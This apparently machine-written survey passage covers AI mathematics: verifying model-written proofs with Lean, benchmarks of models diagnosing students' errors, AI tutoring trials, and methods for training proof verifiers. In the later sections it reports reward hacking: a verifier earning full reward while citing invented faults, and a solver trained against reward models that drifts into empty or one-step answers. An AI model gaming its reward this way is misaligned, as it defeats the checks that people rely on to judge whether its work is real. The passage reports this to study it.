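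In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs or correct statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

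A reader who accepted the first manuscript's result could have found every later step in the other two convincing. A finished proof in Lean can't simply assume such a result, because it has to include everything it depends on or draw it from work Lean has already checked. Lean would have rejected an argument that needed the wrong sign.

But many of the results had no formal proof. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, gives OpenAI's count as 300 main results with Lean proofs across 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the results without formal proofs might contain errors. Mathematicians still have to read those arguments or trust a model to do it. Sound proofs may also have been scarce among the model's attempts, since OpenAI had given it about 4,000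 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). A judge's approval is least reliable when few of the proofs it grades are sound.

Translating research proofs into Lean remains difficult. MathArena gave models 41 statements from recent papers and asked for complete Lean proofs. GPT-5.5 proved seven (17%), although it answered 74% of MathArena's research questions with final answers. Some of the Lean proofs could run to thousands of lines. A failed translation is also only weak evidence of an error in the original argument.

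The company noze explains in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* that Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians care about. Suppose the conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the translator writes "some even number" by mistake. Lean will accept 4 = 2 + 2 as a proof, which is correct for the mistaken statement but leaves the original conjecture open.

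A careful reader also has to look for shortcuts. Lean's "sorry" command marks a gap that the author means to fill later, and Lean accepts anything built on it as if the missing part were there. noze found no such gaps in the main files of the ten results it examined. Checking this way is easier than reading a long proof, because the reader can search for the command by name and compare one formal statement with one conjecture.

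Formal checking replaces the judge only in deciding whether a proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't measure partial progress, such as a promising start worth 3 points out of 7, or identify what the writer of a failed proof misunderstood.

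## Diagnosing students' mistakes

Researchers in teacher education treat the ability to work out what students have misunderstood as a distinct kind of knowledge. In 1986 the educational psychologist Lee Shulman argued that a good teacher needs both a thorough knowledge of the subject and "pedagogical content knowledge", which includes knowing which topics students find hard and what wrong ideas they tend to have when they start learning them.

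Deborah Ball, who studies mathematics teaching, developed the idea further with her colleagues. In one of their examples, a pupil works out 307 − 168 and gets 261. Any adult who can subtract will get 139 and see that the pupil is wrong. A teacher also needs to see that the pupil took the smaller digit from the larger one in every column. A pupil who borrows but forgets to reduce the next column gets 249 instead, and needs different help.

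A person can know a subject well and still be bad at explaining other people's mistakes in it. It is harder to tell whether language models have the same weakness, because few tests have the same models solve problems, mark solutions and help students.

### The same models as solvers, markers and tutors

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) did this with eight models in *MathTutorBench*. Each model had to solve problems from GSM8K, judge whether solutions were correct, and name the first error or report that there was none. It also had to reach the correct answer after reading a conversation in which a student had given a wrong one. Finally, it had to write a tutor's next reply to a student. A small model trained to prefer hints and questions over replies that give away the answer compared each reply with a real teacher's.

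| Model | Problems solved (%) | Verdict (F1) | Error location (F1) | Correction (%) | Reply beat the teacher's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 94 | 75 | 57 | 74 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91 | 71 | 56 | 19 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 67 | 37 | 84 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88 | 43 | 47 | 49 | 6 |
| SocraticLM | 73 | 5 | 39 | 23 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 63 | 29 | 9 | 61 |
| ScienceTutor | 62 | 66 | 29 | 16 | 37 |
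| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 67 | 41 | 13 | 64 |

LearnLM, which Google built for tutoring, ranks first or ties for first on every measure except correction. The other models' ranks vary more from one measure to another. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between solving problems and locating errors is 0.66, but between solving problems and the quality of replies it is 0.18. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88% of the problems, but its replies beat the teacher's 6% of the time, while Llama-3.2-3B solved 60% and its replies beat the teacher's 64% of the time.

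Macina and colleagues conclude that language models have a trade-off between subject expertise and teaching ability. Across the eight models, the two show little relation, but SocraticLM fits the claim. Its developers made it by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on tutoring conversations. This raised its share of winning replies from 6% to 39%, but its solving score fell from 88% to 73%, and it became worse at judging solutions and locating errors.

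The teaching score mostly measures style, so a tutor could do well by asking a good general question without having understood the student's mistake. The score also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt listed what a good tutor does, GPT-4o's replies beat the teacher's 82% of the time, up from 50%.

The marking scores are weaker than they look. Half of the solutions were flawed, so a model that called every solution flawed would score 67 for its verdicts, and one that always reported no mistake would score 50 for location. Only LearnLM and Llama-3.1-70B beat both figures. GPT-4o's location score is surprisingly low, since Srivatsa and colleagues found that it located 54.5% of the errors in the flawed half of the same collection. If it did equally well here, it must have accepted only about 20% of the sound solutions. The score may instead come from the smaller GPT-4o-mini,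 which is named in the paper's description of the experiment.

Correction scores differ even more from solving scores. Llama-3.1-70B solved 91% of the problems by itself but reached the right answer in only 19% of the conversations. In the rest, it may have adopted the student's wrong answer or held back the right one, as a tutor often should, and the score counts both as failures.

For *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) had teachers mark the first error in 1,002 wrong "student" solutions, which were written by GPT-3.5 rather than by children. The model attempted each problem 50 times, and the collection contains its most common wrong solution. A child who applies a faulty rule may make quite different errors.

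Many tutoring models read a student's work and respond in one step, and sometimes they treat a wrong solution as right. Daheim and colleagues tested whether checking the work in a separate step would improve the reply. They had one model check the solution and another use its findings to write the reply. One version of the checker lined up the student's steps with those of a correct solution and listed the missing, extra and matching ones. Teachers judged the resulting replies to be better targeted and more often correct. The improvement was much larger when the checker's findings were right, so errors in diagnosis affect what a tutor tells the student.

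### How tutors respond to a mistake

A tutor can respond to a mistake without diagnosing it. Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, collected replies to students' mistakes from seven language models and human tutors. In one conversation, a student answered 50 when asked for 5 times 6. The tutor replied that 50 is 5 times 10 and invited the student to try again. Annotators rated the reply as clearly identifying the mistake, although it doesn't explain why the student said 50.

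Every conversation contained a mistake or some confusion. Of the 1,547 tutor replies in the test set, 74% clearly identified the mistake and 17% did not identify it at all. Only 58% clearly showed where the mistake was, and 34% gave no indication.

More than 50 teams then built systems to predict the annotators' ratings. Their scores measure how well the systems judged the tutors' replies, not how well models find students' mistakes. The main measure was macro F1, which averages the scores for "yes", "to some extent" and "no", so that the rarer ratings count as much as the common one. The best score was 71.8 for mistake identification and 59.8 for mistake location. When the organisers merged "to some extent" with "yes", the best scores rose to 91.9 and 84.0, so borderline replies caused much of the difficulty.

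Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, scored replies from the same collection by adding up ratings for identifying the mistake, locating it, giving guidance and making the next step clear. On average, the larger models scored close to expert tutors, while novice tutors scored much lower than the experts. The models wrote longer and more polite replies, but pressed students less often to explain their reasoning or reconsider an answer. Ratings tended to be higher for replies with more of this pressing and lower for more polite ones.

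A model that replies well to one mistake may still make errors elsewhere in the conversation. In *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025), people posed as students and asked ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, for help with college algebra. Reviewers judged 90% of the conversations to be good tutoring, but only 56.6% were free of errors. When the models solved the same kinds of problems directly, they got 85.5% of the final answers right. But a model has more chances to make an error in a conversation than in a single answer. If each of five replies had a 90% chance of being correct, all five would be correct only 59% of the time.

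### Reading handwritten work

To diagnose a mistake on paper, a model must first be able to read what the student wrote or drew. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in eleven vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models answered questions about 2,030 images of real schoolwork, such as how many triangles a student had drawn. The images showed students' answers to 188 problems, and teachers had described each image.

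All eleven models did worse when the work contained an error. Harder problems might cause both more student errors and more reading errors, so Lucy and colleagues compared responses to the same problem:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁sᵢⱼ + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the model's average score for describing response i to problem j, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't. The term uⱼ accounts for the problem's difficulty, and εᵢⱼ is the residual. The effect of correctness, β₁, ranged from 5.9 points for GPT-5 to 10.1 points for Llama 4 Scout.

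Students who make mistakes might also write less neatly. To test whether this explained the gap, one researcher redrew 336 responses on a digital canvas, keeping the content and layout the same. The gap shrank for three of the four models tested but didn't disappear for any.

| Model | Gap on original images (points) | Gap on redrawn images (points) | Wrong answers matching a correct student's work |
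|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9 | 9.6 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.2 | 7.3 | 31% |

The last column suggests why the gap remains. In one case, a student had drawn 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, but the model reported 9, the number in a correct drawing. Between 29% and 35% of the models' wrong answers analysed matched what correct students had produced. The models apparently filled in what they expected to see. This differs from answer confirmation bias because the correct answer isn't on the page. Some matches could be luck, particularly on questions with few plausible answers, and most of the wrong answers didn't match.

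The models did worst on questions about whether the student was right. Giving them a teacher's written description of the work improved their answers, so poor reading was part of the problem. But even with the description, they did worse on these questions than they did on other kinds without one. On yes-or-no questions about correctness, some models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some tended to report errors that weren't there, while others overlooked real ones, and models from the same company didn't consistently make the same kind of mistake.

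All eleven models date from 2025, so their exact scores are a poor guide to the best current ones. The comparison within each problem is still useful evidence that a model's average accuracy can overstate how well it serves the students who need most help.

### Predicting the next wrong answer

MalruleLib tests diagnosis by asking a model to predict a student's next wrong answer. Researchers were already predicting students' mistakes in the 1970s. In their BUGGY project, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton represented pupils' errors as small changes to a correct procedure, and used the altered procedures to explain old mistakes, predict new ones and write diagnostic tests.

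MalruleLib applies the same approach to 101 faulty rules from research on mathematics learning. Chen and colleagues wrote each rule as a program that can produce a student's wrong answer and working for many problems. For example, a student who always adds before subtracting will work out 29 − 28 + 12 as −11. If the temperature starts at 45°F, falls by 5 and then rises by 3, the same student should say that it ends at 37°F.

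The researchers tested whether nine models could solve problems correctly and whether they could predict a student's next wrong answer from one earlier mistake. The new problem used either the same template as the earlier problem or a different template. In a separate test, the researchers described the faulty rule in words and asked the models to apply it. The table gives percentages for four of the models and the average for all nine.

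| Model | Solved correctly | Predicted, same template | Predicted, different template | Applied a described rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.0 | 77.1 | 56.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning | 70.1 | 74.2 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70.4 | 47.7 | 34.6 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 25.3 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Average of nine | 65.7 | 56.1 | 40.5 | 32.3 |

On average, the models solved 65.7% of the problems but predicted only 40.5% of the wrong answers when the template changed. They predicted 46.5% when they could see the student's working. Llama-3.3-70B solved more problems than gpt-oss-120b but was much worse at predicting the student's answers. Prediction scores also varied by subject, from 29% in coordinate geometry to 82% in functions.

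Chen and colleagues suggest that the models' training is part of the cause. The training data contains a lot of carefully selected correct reasoning, but few examples in which someone consistently follows a wrong procedure and the wrong answer is the intended result. Further training then teaches models to be helpful and correct mistakes, which conflicts with imitating a student who makes them.

The results fit this explanation, though the experiment didn't vary the training data. Models often failed to follow the faulty rule even when the prompt stated it, so inferring the rule can't be their only difficulty. A model may therefore recognise a student's misunderstanding but still get a low prediction score because it fails to reproduce the mistakes that the misunderstanding causes.

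The size of the gap is uncertain for two more reasons. First, a wrong answer such as (−2)² = −4 can fit several faulty rules, so even an excellent teacher might not always predict a student's next answer. Second, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-120b scored within about a point of each other on school mathematics, even though they differ greatly in size and reasoning ability. Unclear problems or overly strict marking may have lowered the stronger models' scores. If so, their real solving ability is higher and the gap is wider than the table suggests.

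### Detecting a mistake and naming the misconception

*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested detection and diagnosis separately in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For detection, the models judged whether students' replies from MathDial, a collection of tutoring conversations, were correct, as about three-quarters of them were. For diagnosis, the models chose the misconception behind each of 220 student errors from a list of 55, so random guessing would be right less than 2% of the time.

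| Model | Detection (macro F1) | Diagnosis, best of five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.2 | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.3 | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.8 | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 33.2% |
| Phi-4 | 34.5 | 47.7% |

Mistral-7B was the best at detection but the worst at naming the misconception. Phi-4 was the worst at detection but ranked second at naming the misconception. Lee and colleagues conclude that the two tasks draw on different abilities.

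That may be right, but results from five small models aren't enough to establish it. Mistral-7B led by only 1.9 points, and it did poorly at detection on two other collections. Its diagnosis score rose from 7.7% to 24.1% when the prompt included five examples, so it may have had trouble with the format of the task. All the detection scores were also low. Mistral-7B judged 63% of the replies correctly, while calling every reply correct would have been right about 75% of the time.

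Seeing more of the conversation made the models more likely to call a student's reply incorrect, but no better at telling correct replies from incorrect ones. On average, they called 56% of the MathDial replies incorrect when they saw only the latest reply, and 80% when they saw the whole conversation. With the whole conversation, they caught more of the mistakes but also rejected more of the correct replies. This looked like an improvement on the two collections that contained only incorrect replies, because there were no correct replies to reject.

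Lee and colleagues also tested whether tutoring works better when the tutor knows the right diagnosis. GPT-5-mini played a student with a particular misconception, received several turns of tutoring and then tried a new problem. It succeeded 76.6% of the time when the tutor had the correct diagnosis, 78.5% when the tutor had none and 80.8% when the researchers gave the tutor a wrong one. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

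The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated student may have recovered after any reasonable explanation. Daheim and colleagues found that better checking improved the replies. This result doesn't contradict theirs, because a better reply doesn't necessarily change whether this student succeeds. The measure of success also affected the results more than the diagnosis did. In another experiment with the same student model, the success rate for the same conversations was 42.1% when measured by exact matching of the final answer and 81.3% when a model judged the student's understanding.

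Small tutors may also be unable to use a correct diagnosis because they often get basic facts wrong. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) used GPT-5 to check tutors' replies for factual errors, such as wrong numbers or invented details of the student's work. When the student had made a mistake, 97.5% of GPT-5's own replies passed, compared with 15.9% of GPT-4.1-nano's and 2.1% of Qwen3-8B's. GPT-5 may have favoured its own replies, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. We can therefore infer little from Lee and colleagues' null result about what a leading model would do with a correct diagnosis.

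### Steering students towards another solution

A student's approach can differ from the tutor's without being wrong. *MUSE* (Cen and Sonkar, 2026) tested how tutors handle this, using 150 programming problems that each had three valid solutions of differing efficiency. A simulated student proposed one of the solutions, always a different one from the tutor's if the tutor had already suggested an approach.

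Across four open models, tutors supported the student's approach in only 28% to 59% of conversations, depending on the model and the set-up. General advice counted as support, so in the rest the tutor guided the student towards another solution. In one problem, the student had to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The student suggested comparing each number with all the later ones, which works but is slow. The tutor called this a good start, then pointed the student towards a faster method that looks up the missing number.

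The tutors weren't simply guiding students to the best solution, which a teacher might reasonably do. When they recommended a specific method at the start, they chose the slowest one more often than the fastest. After the student had finished, when a better method could have taught them something, the tutors often stayed with the existing one. In about 6% to 7% of conversations, they moved to a less efficient method.

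Asking "What's your current approach to the problem?" before giving advice helped three of the four models support students whose reasoning was sound, but Llama 3.3 70B didn't improve. In half of the set-ups, the student gave a faulty reason for a valid approach, so the tutor needed to correct the reason without discarding the approach. To do this, the tutor has to follow the student's own method, which is also why a corrected version of the student's solution can help a model locate errors.

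### Effects on learning

Classroom trials of AI tutors have found modest effects at best. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) summarises a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. Khanmigo raised standardised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Practice on Khan Academy without the AI tutor has produced a similar gain. Human tutoring produces an average gain of 0.32 standard deviations, which would move the same student to about the 63rd percentile.

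In a separate trial, high-school students used a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of answers. They learned no more than students who practised with a textbook and notes, but the hints prevented the loss of learning that an unrestricted chatbot caused.

Poor diagnosis could explain these results, but so could the way students used the tutor. In the Khanmigo trial, they consulted the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Only about one in seven of their messages asked a mathematical question or offered any reasoning, so even a very capable tutor could not have diagnosed much from them.

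Asher and colleagues avoided this problem by having the tutor step in after every attempt. Their participants were 400 adults learning online to write equations for fencing problems. After a mistake, one group saw only the correct equation, and another also read a general explanation. A third group received the general explanation and a short account of their own error, written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The last group worked through the problem with the same model, which asked questions and held back the answer. The model already had the correct equation and an explanation, so it didn't need to solve the problem first.

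Adding the personalised accounts to the general explanation produced no detectable gain. They may have been redundant, and the test scores don't show whether they identified the right misunderstanding. Participants who answered the tutor's questions scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two explanation groups on problems like those they had practised. The difference was only just statistically significant and didn't extend to the other test questions. These participants also spent nearly twice as long practising, which may account for some of their advantage.

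In one conversation, the tutor's questions revealed why a participant had written the wrong equation. A dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The participant wrote x + 2y = 500, which could mean that they had forgotten a side. When the tutor asked about a yard without a gate, they correctly gave 2x + 2y = 500. When the tutor asked about the gate, they removed a whole side again, explaining that "we don't need that side". This explanation made it clear that they thought the gate replaced the entire side. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the full length or just 10 feet, and the participant wrote 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

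## Whether prompting and training close the gap

A model that misses an error may have the knowledge to recognise it but fail to use it, in which case better instructions might be enough. If it lacks the knowledge, it needs more training.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models already have much of the knowledge needed to verify proofs. The study compared two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open ones: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. The models judged three sets of model-written olympiad proofs that people had graded, without a reference solution or marking scheme to work from.

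Averaged over all the sets and three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models were within about 10 points of the frontier ones, but they were less consistent. The share of proofs that got the same verdict three times in a row was up to 25 points lower. Most of the accuracy gap came from missed errors. On average, the small models' rate of missed errors was 13.3 points higher, while the false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points.

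Changing the prompt could matter more than changing the model. A strict prompt that demanded step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points. With this prompt, most models caught nearly all errors but rejected many sound proofs. If GPT-5.2 caught at least as many errors as before, a drop that large means it rejected about 55 more of every 100 sound proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that a model grading one step at a time can overlook how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

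### Two ways to miss an error

The researchers read the small models' mistakes and found two common failures. In the first, the model repeats the proof's flawed reasoning and approves it. One proof combined inequalities invalidly, and gpt-oss-120b copied the step into its assessment without testing it. A simple mistake of this kind is to subtract one inequality from another. Both 5 < 6 and 1 < 4 are true, but 5 − 1 < 6 − 4 is false. In the second failure, the model repairs the proof without saying so. When a proof left out some cases, gpt-oss-120b invented the missing justification and accepted the proof, much as GPT-6 Astra supplied the missing algebra in the toy-car problem.

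To find out whether gpt-oss-120b could detect such errors at all, the researchers first had GPT-5 Mini label the errors in 140 flawed proofs, using a correct proof and the marking scheme. They checked 15 of the labels by hand. They then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, revise a set of prompts, aiming for at least one prompt per proof that led gpt-oss-120b to name the labelled error.

The search produced 12 prompts. One has the model check that each conclusion follows from its premises, and another has it look for counterexamples to every lemma. A third uses the model's tendency to fill gaps by having it repair the proof, then reject the proof if it needed repairs. Together, the prompts caught 137 of the 140 errors (135 according to the paper's introduction), while the strictest single prompt caught 108. The same prompts caught 137 errors with gpt-oss-20b and 90 with Qwen3.5-35B,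 although about 15% of those catches didn't match the labelled error.

This is good evidence that gpt-oss-120b can recognise most of these errors, but the figure overstates its ability. The search tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs, and gpt-oss-120b itself judged whether its objections matched the labels. A model with 12 chances to object is also more likely to hit on the real error, just as Gemini 3 Pro broke far more programs with 100 attempts at each.

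### Why catching more errors is not enough

Someone marking a new proof doesn't know which of the 12 prompts to trust. Rejecting a proof whenever any prompt leads to an objection would catch nearly every flaw. But individual prompts rejected up to 37.3% of sound proofs, and combining them this way could only raise that figure.

Suppose one check accepts 80% of sound proofs and catches 60% of flawed ones, and a grader runs 12 independent checks of this quality on each proof. The result depends heavily on how the grader combines them:

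| Rule for accepting a proof | Sound accepted | Flawed caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single check accepts it | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| All 12 checks accept it | 7% | over 99.9% | 53% |
| At least 8 of the 12 accept it | 93% | 94% | 94% |

Requiring all 12 to accept catches practically every error, yet it is barely better than tossing a coin.

Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search, this time for the best balanced accuracy, and chose a vote of 8 in 12. Five of the 12 calls use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a different specialised one. Real checks share many mistakes, so the gains were much smaller than in the example. The paper reports that the largest gain in balanced accuracy was 9.1 points, although its figures for Qwen3.5-35B on one set show a gain of 9.7 points, from 75.5% to 85.2%. The models also became steadier, by up to 15.9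 points.

On one set of 1,000 proofs, including those used in the search, gpt-oss-120b with the vote caught 86% of the flawed proofs and accepted 86% of the sound ones. No other model rejected fewer sound proofs, but GPT-5.2 caught 95% of the flawed ones.

The improvement seems to have come from asking different questions separately. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times worked less well, even when the researchers chose the voting threshold afterwards. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt barely helped.

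The vote also improved results for models and sets of proofs not used in the tuning, so the gain carried over to some extent. But all the proofs were for olympiad-level problems. With a general prompt, gpt-oss-120b rejected only 38.7% of the flawed proofs in Kong and colleagues' undergraduate and doctoral-level set, and it is unclear how much the vote would help on those proofs.

### Learning from comparison with a correct solution

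Training a critic model usually requires examples of good marking, which are expensive to collect. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, had a model produce its own. Their method, SCRIT, starts with problems whose answers are known:

1. Seven models solve each problem. SCRIT sorts the solutions by final answer and keeps the problem only if it has at least one right and one wrong solution.
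2. Qwen2.5-72B reads a correct solution, then goes through a different one step by step, stops at the first error and writes a correction.
3. The same model checks the correction without seeing the correct solution. If it finds an error, SCRIT discards the critique.
4. The model trains on the remaining critiques, but no longer sees the correct solution.

The model thus learns to find errors on its own that it first found by comparing the work with a correct solution. When step 2 didn't include a correct solution, the model tended to approve flawed work. Step 3 is meant to remove critiques that approve every line and then reject the answer.

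The table shows the results. The location scores are balanced F1, but stricter than usual because the model also had to correct the solution.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions corrected | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| Error location, GSM8K | 68.9 | 80.2 |
| Error location, MATH | 50.9 | 60.0 |
| Error location, OlympiadBench | 25.5 | 32.5 |
| Error location, Omni-MATH | 20.0 | 27.8 |
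| Error location, PRM800K | 23.7 | 24.6 |

The gain doesn't seem to depend on which model wrote the training solutions. In smaller training runs, solutions from a single model gave average location scores between 39.2 and 40.9, compared with 40.2 for solutions from all seven. Training on mathematics also helped with science, where the share of solutions that ended up correct rose from 52.8% to 61.4%.

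There is more reason to doubt that the gain extends to new kinds of error. The score on PRM800K hardly changed. Step 3 kept 92% of the critiques for GSM8K problems but only 27% of those for olympiad problems, so the training data is weighted towards mistakes on easier problems. SCRIT also sorts solutions by their final answers, so it may teach the model little about right answers reached by bad reasoning.

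Planted errors were also a poor substitute for natural ones. When Tang and colleagues had a model insert errors into correct solutions, it kept making the same simple mistakes. Training on these made the critic worse at correcting solutions, lowering its score from 53.0% before any training to 49.0%. Other methods that plant errors, such as TROJAN for olympiad proofs and OpenAI's CriticGPT for code, may have the same problem.

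### Rewarding the verdict

Reinforcement learning can train a critic without example critiques. The model writes several judgements of the same proof and earns a reward for each one whose verdict matches the human verdict. Training then makes the model more likely to write judgements like those that scored above the group's average.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B this way on the Open Proof Corpus, then tested it on harder proofs from MathArena. They used the corpus's own prompt and the strict prompt that Naik and colleagues later tested. F1 here is the standard F1 score, with sound proofs as the positives.

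| Prompt | Accepted proofs that were sound | Sound proofs accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus prompt, before training | 22.9% | 100.0% | 37.2 |
| Corpus prompt, after training | 54.0% | 94.6% | 68.8 |
| Strict prompt, before training | 57.6% | 87.1% | 69.3 |
| Strict prompt, after training | 49.7% | 95.8% | 65.4 |

With the corpus prompt, training nearly doubled the F1 score on proofs from a different collection. But switching to the strict prompt without training did just as well.

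A second test suggests that the model had mainly become stricter. The test used hard problems with numerical answers, and half of the solutions had wrong answers. Judging from the published figures, the model rejected 56% of the wrong-answer solutions before training and 90% afterwards. But the share of right-answer solutions it accepted fell from 67% to 17%, and its balanced accuracy dropped from about 62% to 53%. Some of the right answers probably rested on bad reasoning, so some of those rejections were probably justified. Still, Mahdavi and colleagues believe the training mostly taught the model to notice stylistic faults, such as missing justifications, and did little to improve its understanding of the mathematics.

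### Rewarding real faults

Rewarding only the verdict has another weakness, which Shao and colleagues encountered while training the verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2. The verifier lists a proof's faults and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. If the reply followed the required format, the original reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. The verifier could therefore earn the full reward by correctly giving a proof 0 while citing a fault it had invented.

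To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. It checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and gives the report a rating m between 0 and 1. The reward became:

reward = (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

An invented fault with a rating of 0 now earns nothing, even if the score is right.

The change improved the verifier's explanations, raising the average rating of its reports from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were no more accurate than before. The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these ratings, so the verifier may partly have learned to write reports that this particular model rates highly.

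As their proof-writing model improved, Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier on that model's latest proofs. In the last two rounds, the models also produced the labels. The verifier checked each proof many times, and the proof was labelled sound if the meta-verifier confirmed none of the verifier's objections. An error that the verifier always misses would therefore enter the training data as sound reasoning. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figures.

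Kong and colleagues also rewarded their verifier for giving the right reason. There was a clear need for this. Across the 11 models they tested, the share of flawed proofs caught was 12.3 points lower on average when the reason had to be right as well. They published results for each stage of their training, which show the trade between missed errors and false alarms:

| Stage | Sound accepted | Flawed caught | Balanced F1 |
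|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the reason as well | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert-marked proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added as sound examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight checks, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Adding mostly flawed proofs to the training data helped the verifier catch more errors but made it worse overall, because it then rejected 43% of the sound proofs. Adding sound examples more than reversed that damage.

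The last stage uses the rule from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), which rejects a proof if any check finds an error. If the eight checks had been independent, the rule would have accepted only 19% of the sound proofs (0.814⁸). It accepted 79.4%, so the checks must have agreed on most of the sound proofs.

GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same test, compared with 82.1 for the trained verifier. But the test had only 94 proofs, and the verifier may have had an advantage on familiar problems because it had trained on other proofs from the same benchmark.

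### Training without labels

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a process reward model without any labels. Their method is a useful test of unused ability, because nobody tells the model where the errors are:

1. Guess where the first error in a solution is. Mark every earlier step with a plus and the suspected step with a minus.
2. Read off the probability that Qwen2.5-14B assigns to those marks.
3. Do this for about 13 solutions in one long text, so that the marks on earlier solutions act as examples for later ones.
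4. Train a copy of the same model to make guesses that score well together.

A model can also get a high score by marking every solution as sound or always blaming the first step. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty when more than about three-quarters of the guesses are of this kind.

The table compares the trained model with Qwen2.5-14B judging each solution separately, without written reasoning.

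| Collection | First error located: before → after | Sound accepted: before → after | Balanced F1: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37% → 44% | 75% → 89% | 49.8 → 58.3 |
| MATH | 33% → 41% | 61% → 72% | 42.8 → 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 22% → 35% | 46% → 55% | 29.4 → 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 19% → 34% | 44% → 48% | 26.6 → 39.8 |

The model improved on both sound and flawed solutions in every collection, so it hadn't simply become stricter. It had trained on solutions from PRM800K, so the gain carried over to other authors and to harder problems. Zheng and colleagues' simpler approach of letting Qwen2.5-14B write critiques and vote scored at least as high, which suggests that much of the knowledge must already have been in the original model. Even after training, the model located fewer than half of the errors.

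A checker faces a harder test when another model trains against it, because that model can learn to exploit whatever the checker misses. Gadetsky and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve problems using rewards from their process reward model, which needs no human labels, and compared this reward model with one trained on human labels. Qwen2.5-7B was submitting empty answers after about 30 rounds of training with the reward model that used human labels. With the label-free one, training went wrong only after about 100 rounds, when Qwen2.5-7B started writing one sensible step and stopping.

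### New authors and new questions

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether training carries over. The judges saw a right and a wrong answer from the same model and had to pick the right one. The researchers trained some judges on answers from four weaker models and others on answers from five stronger ones.

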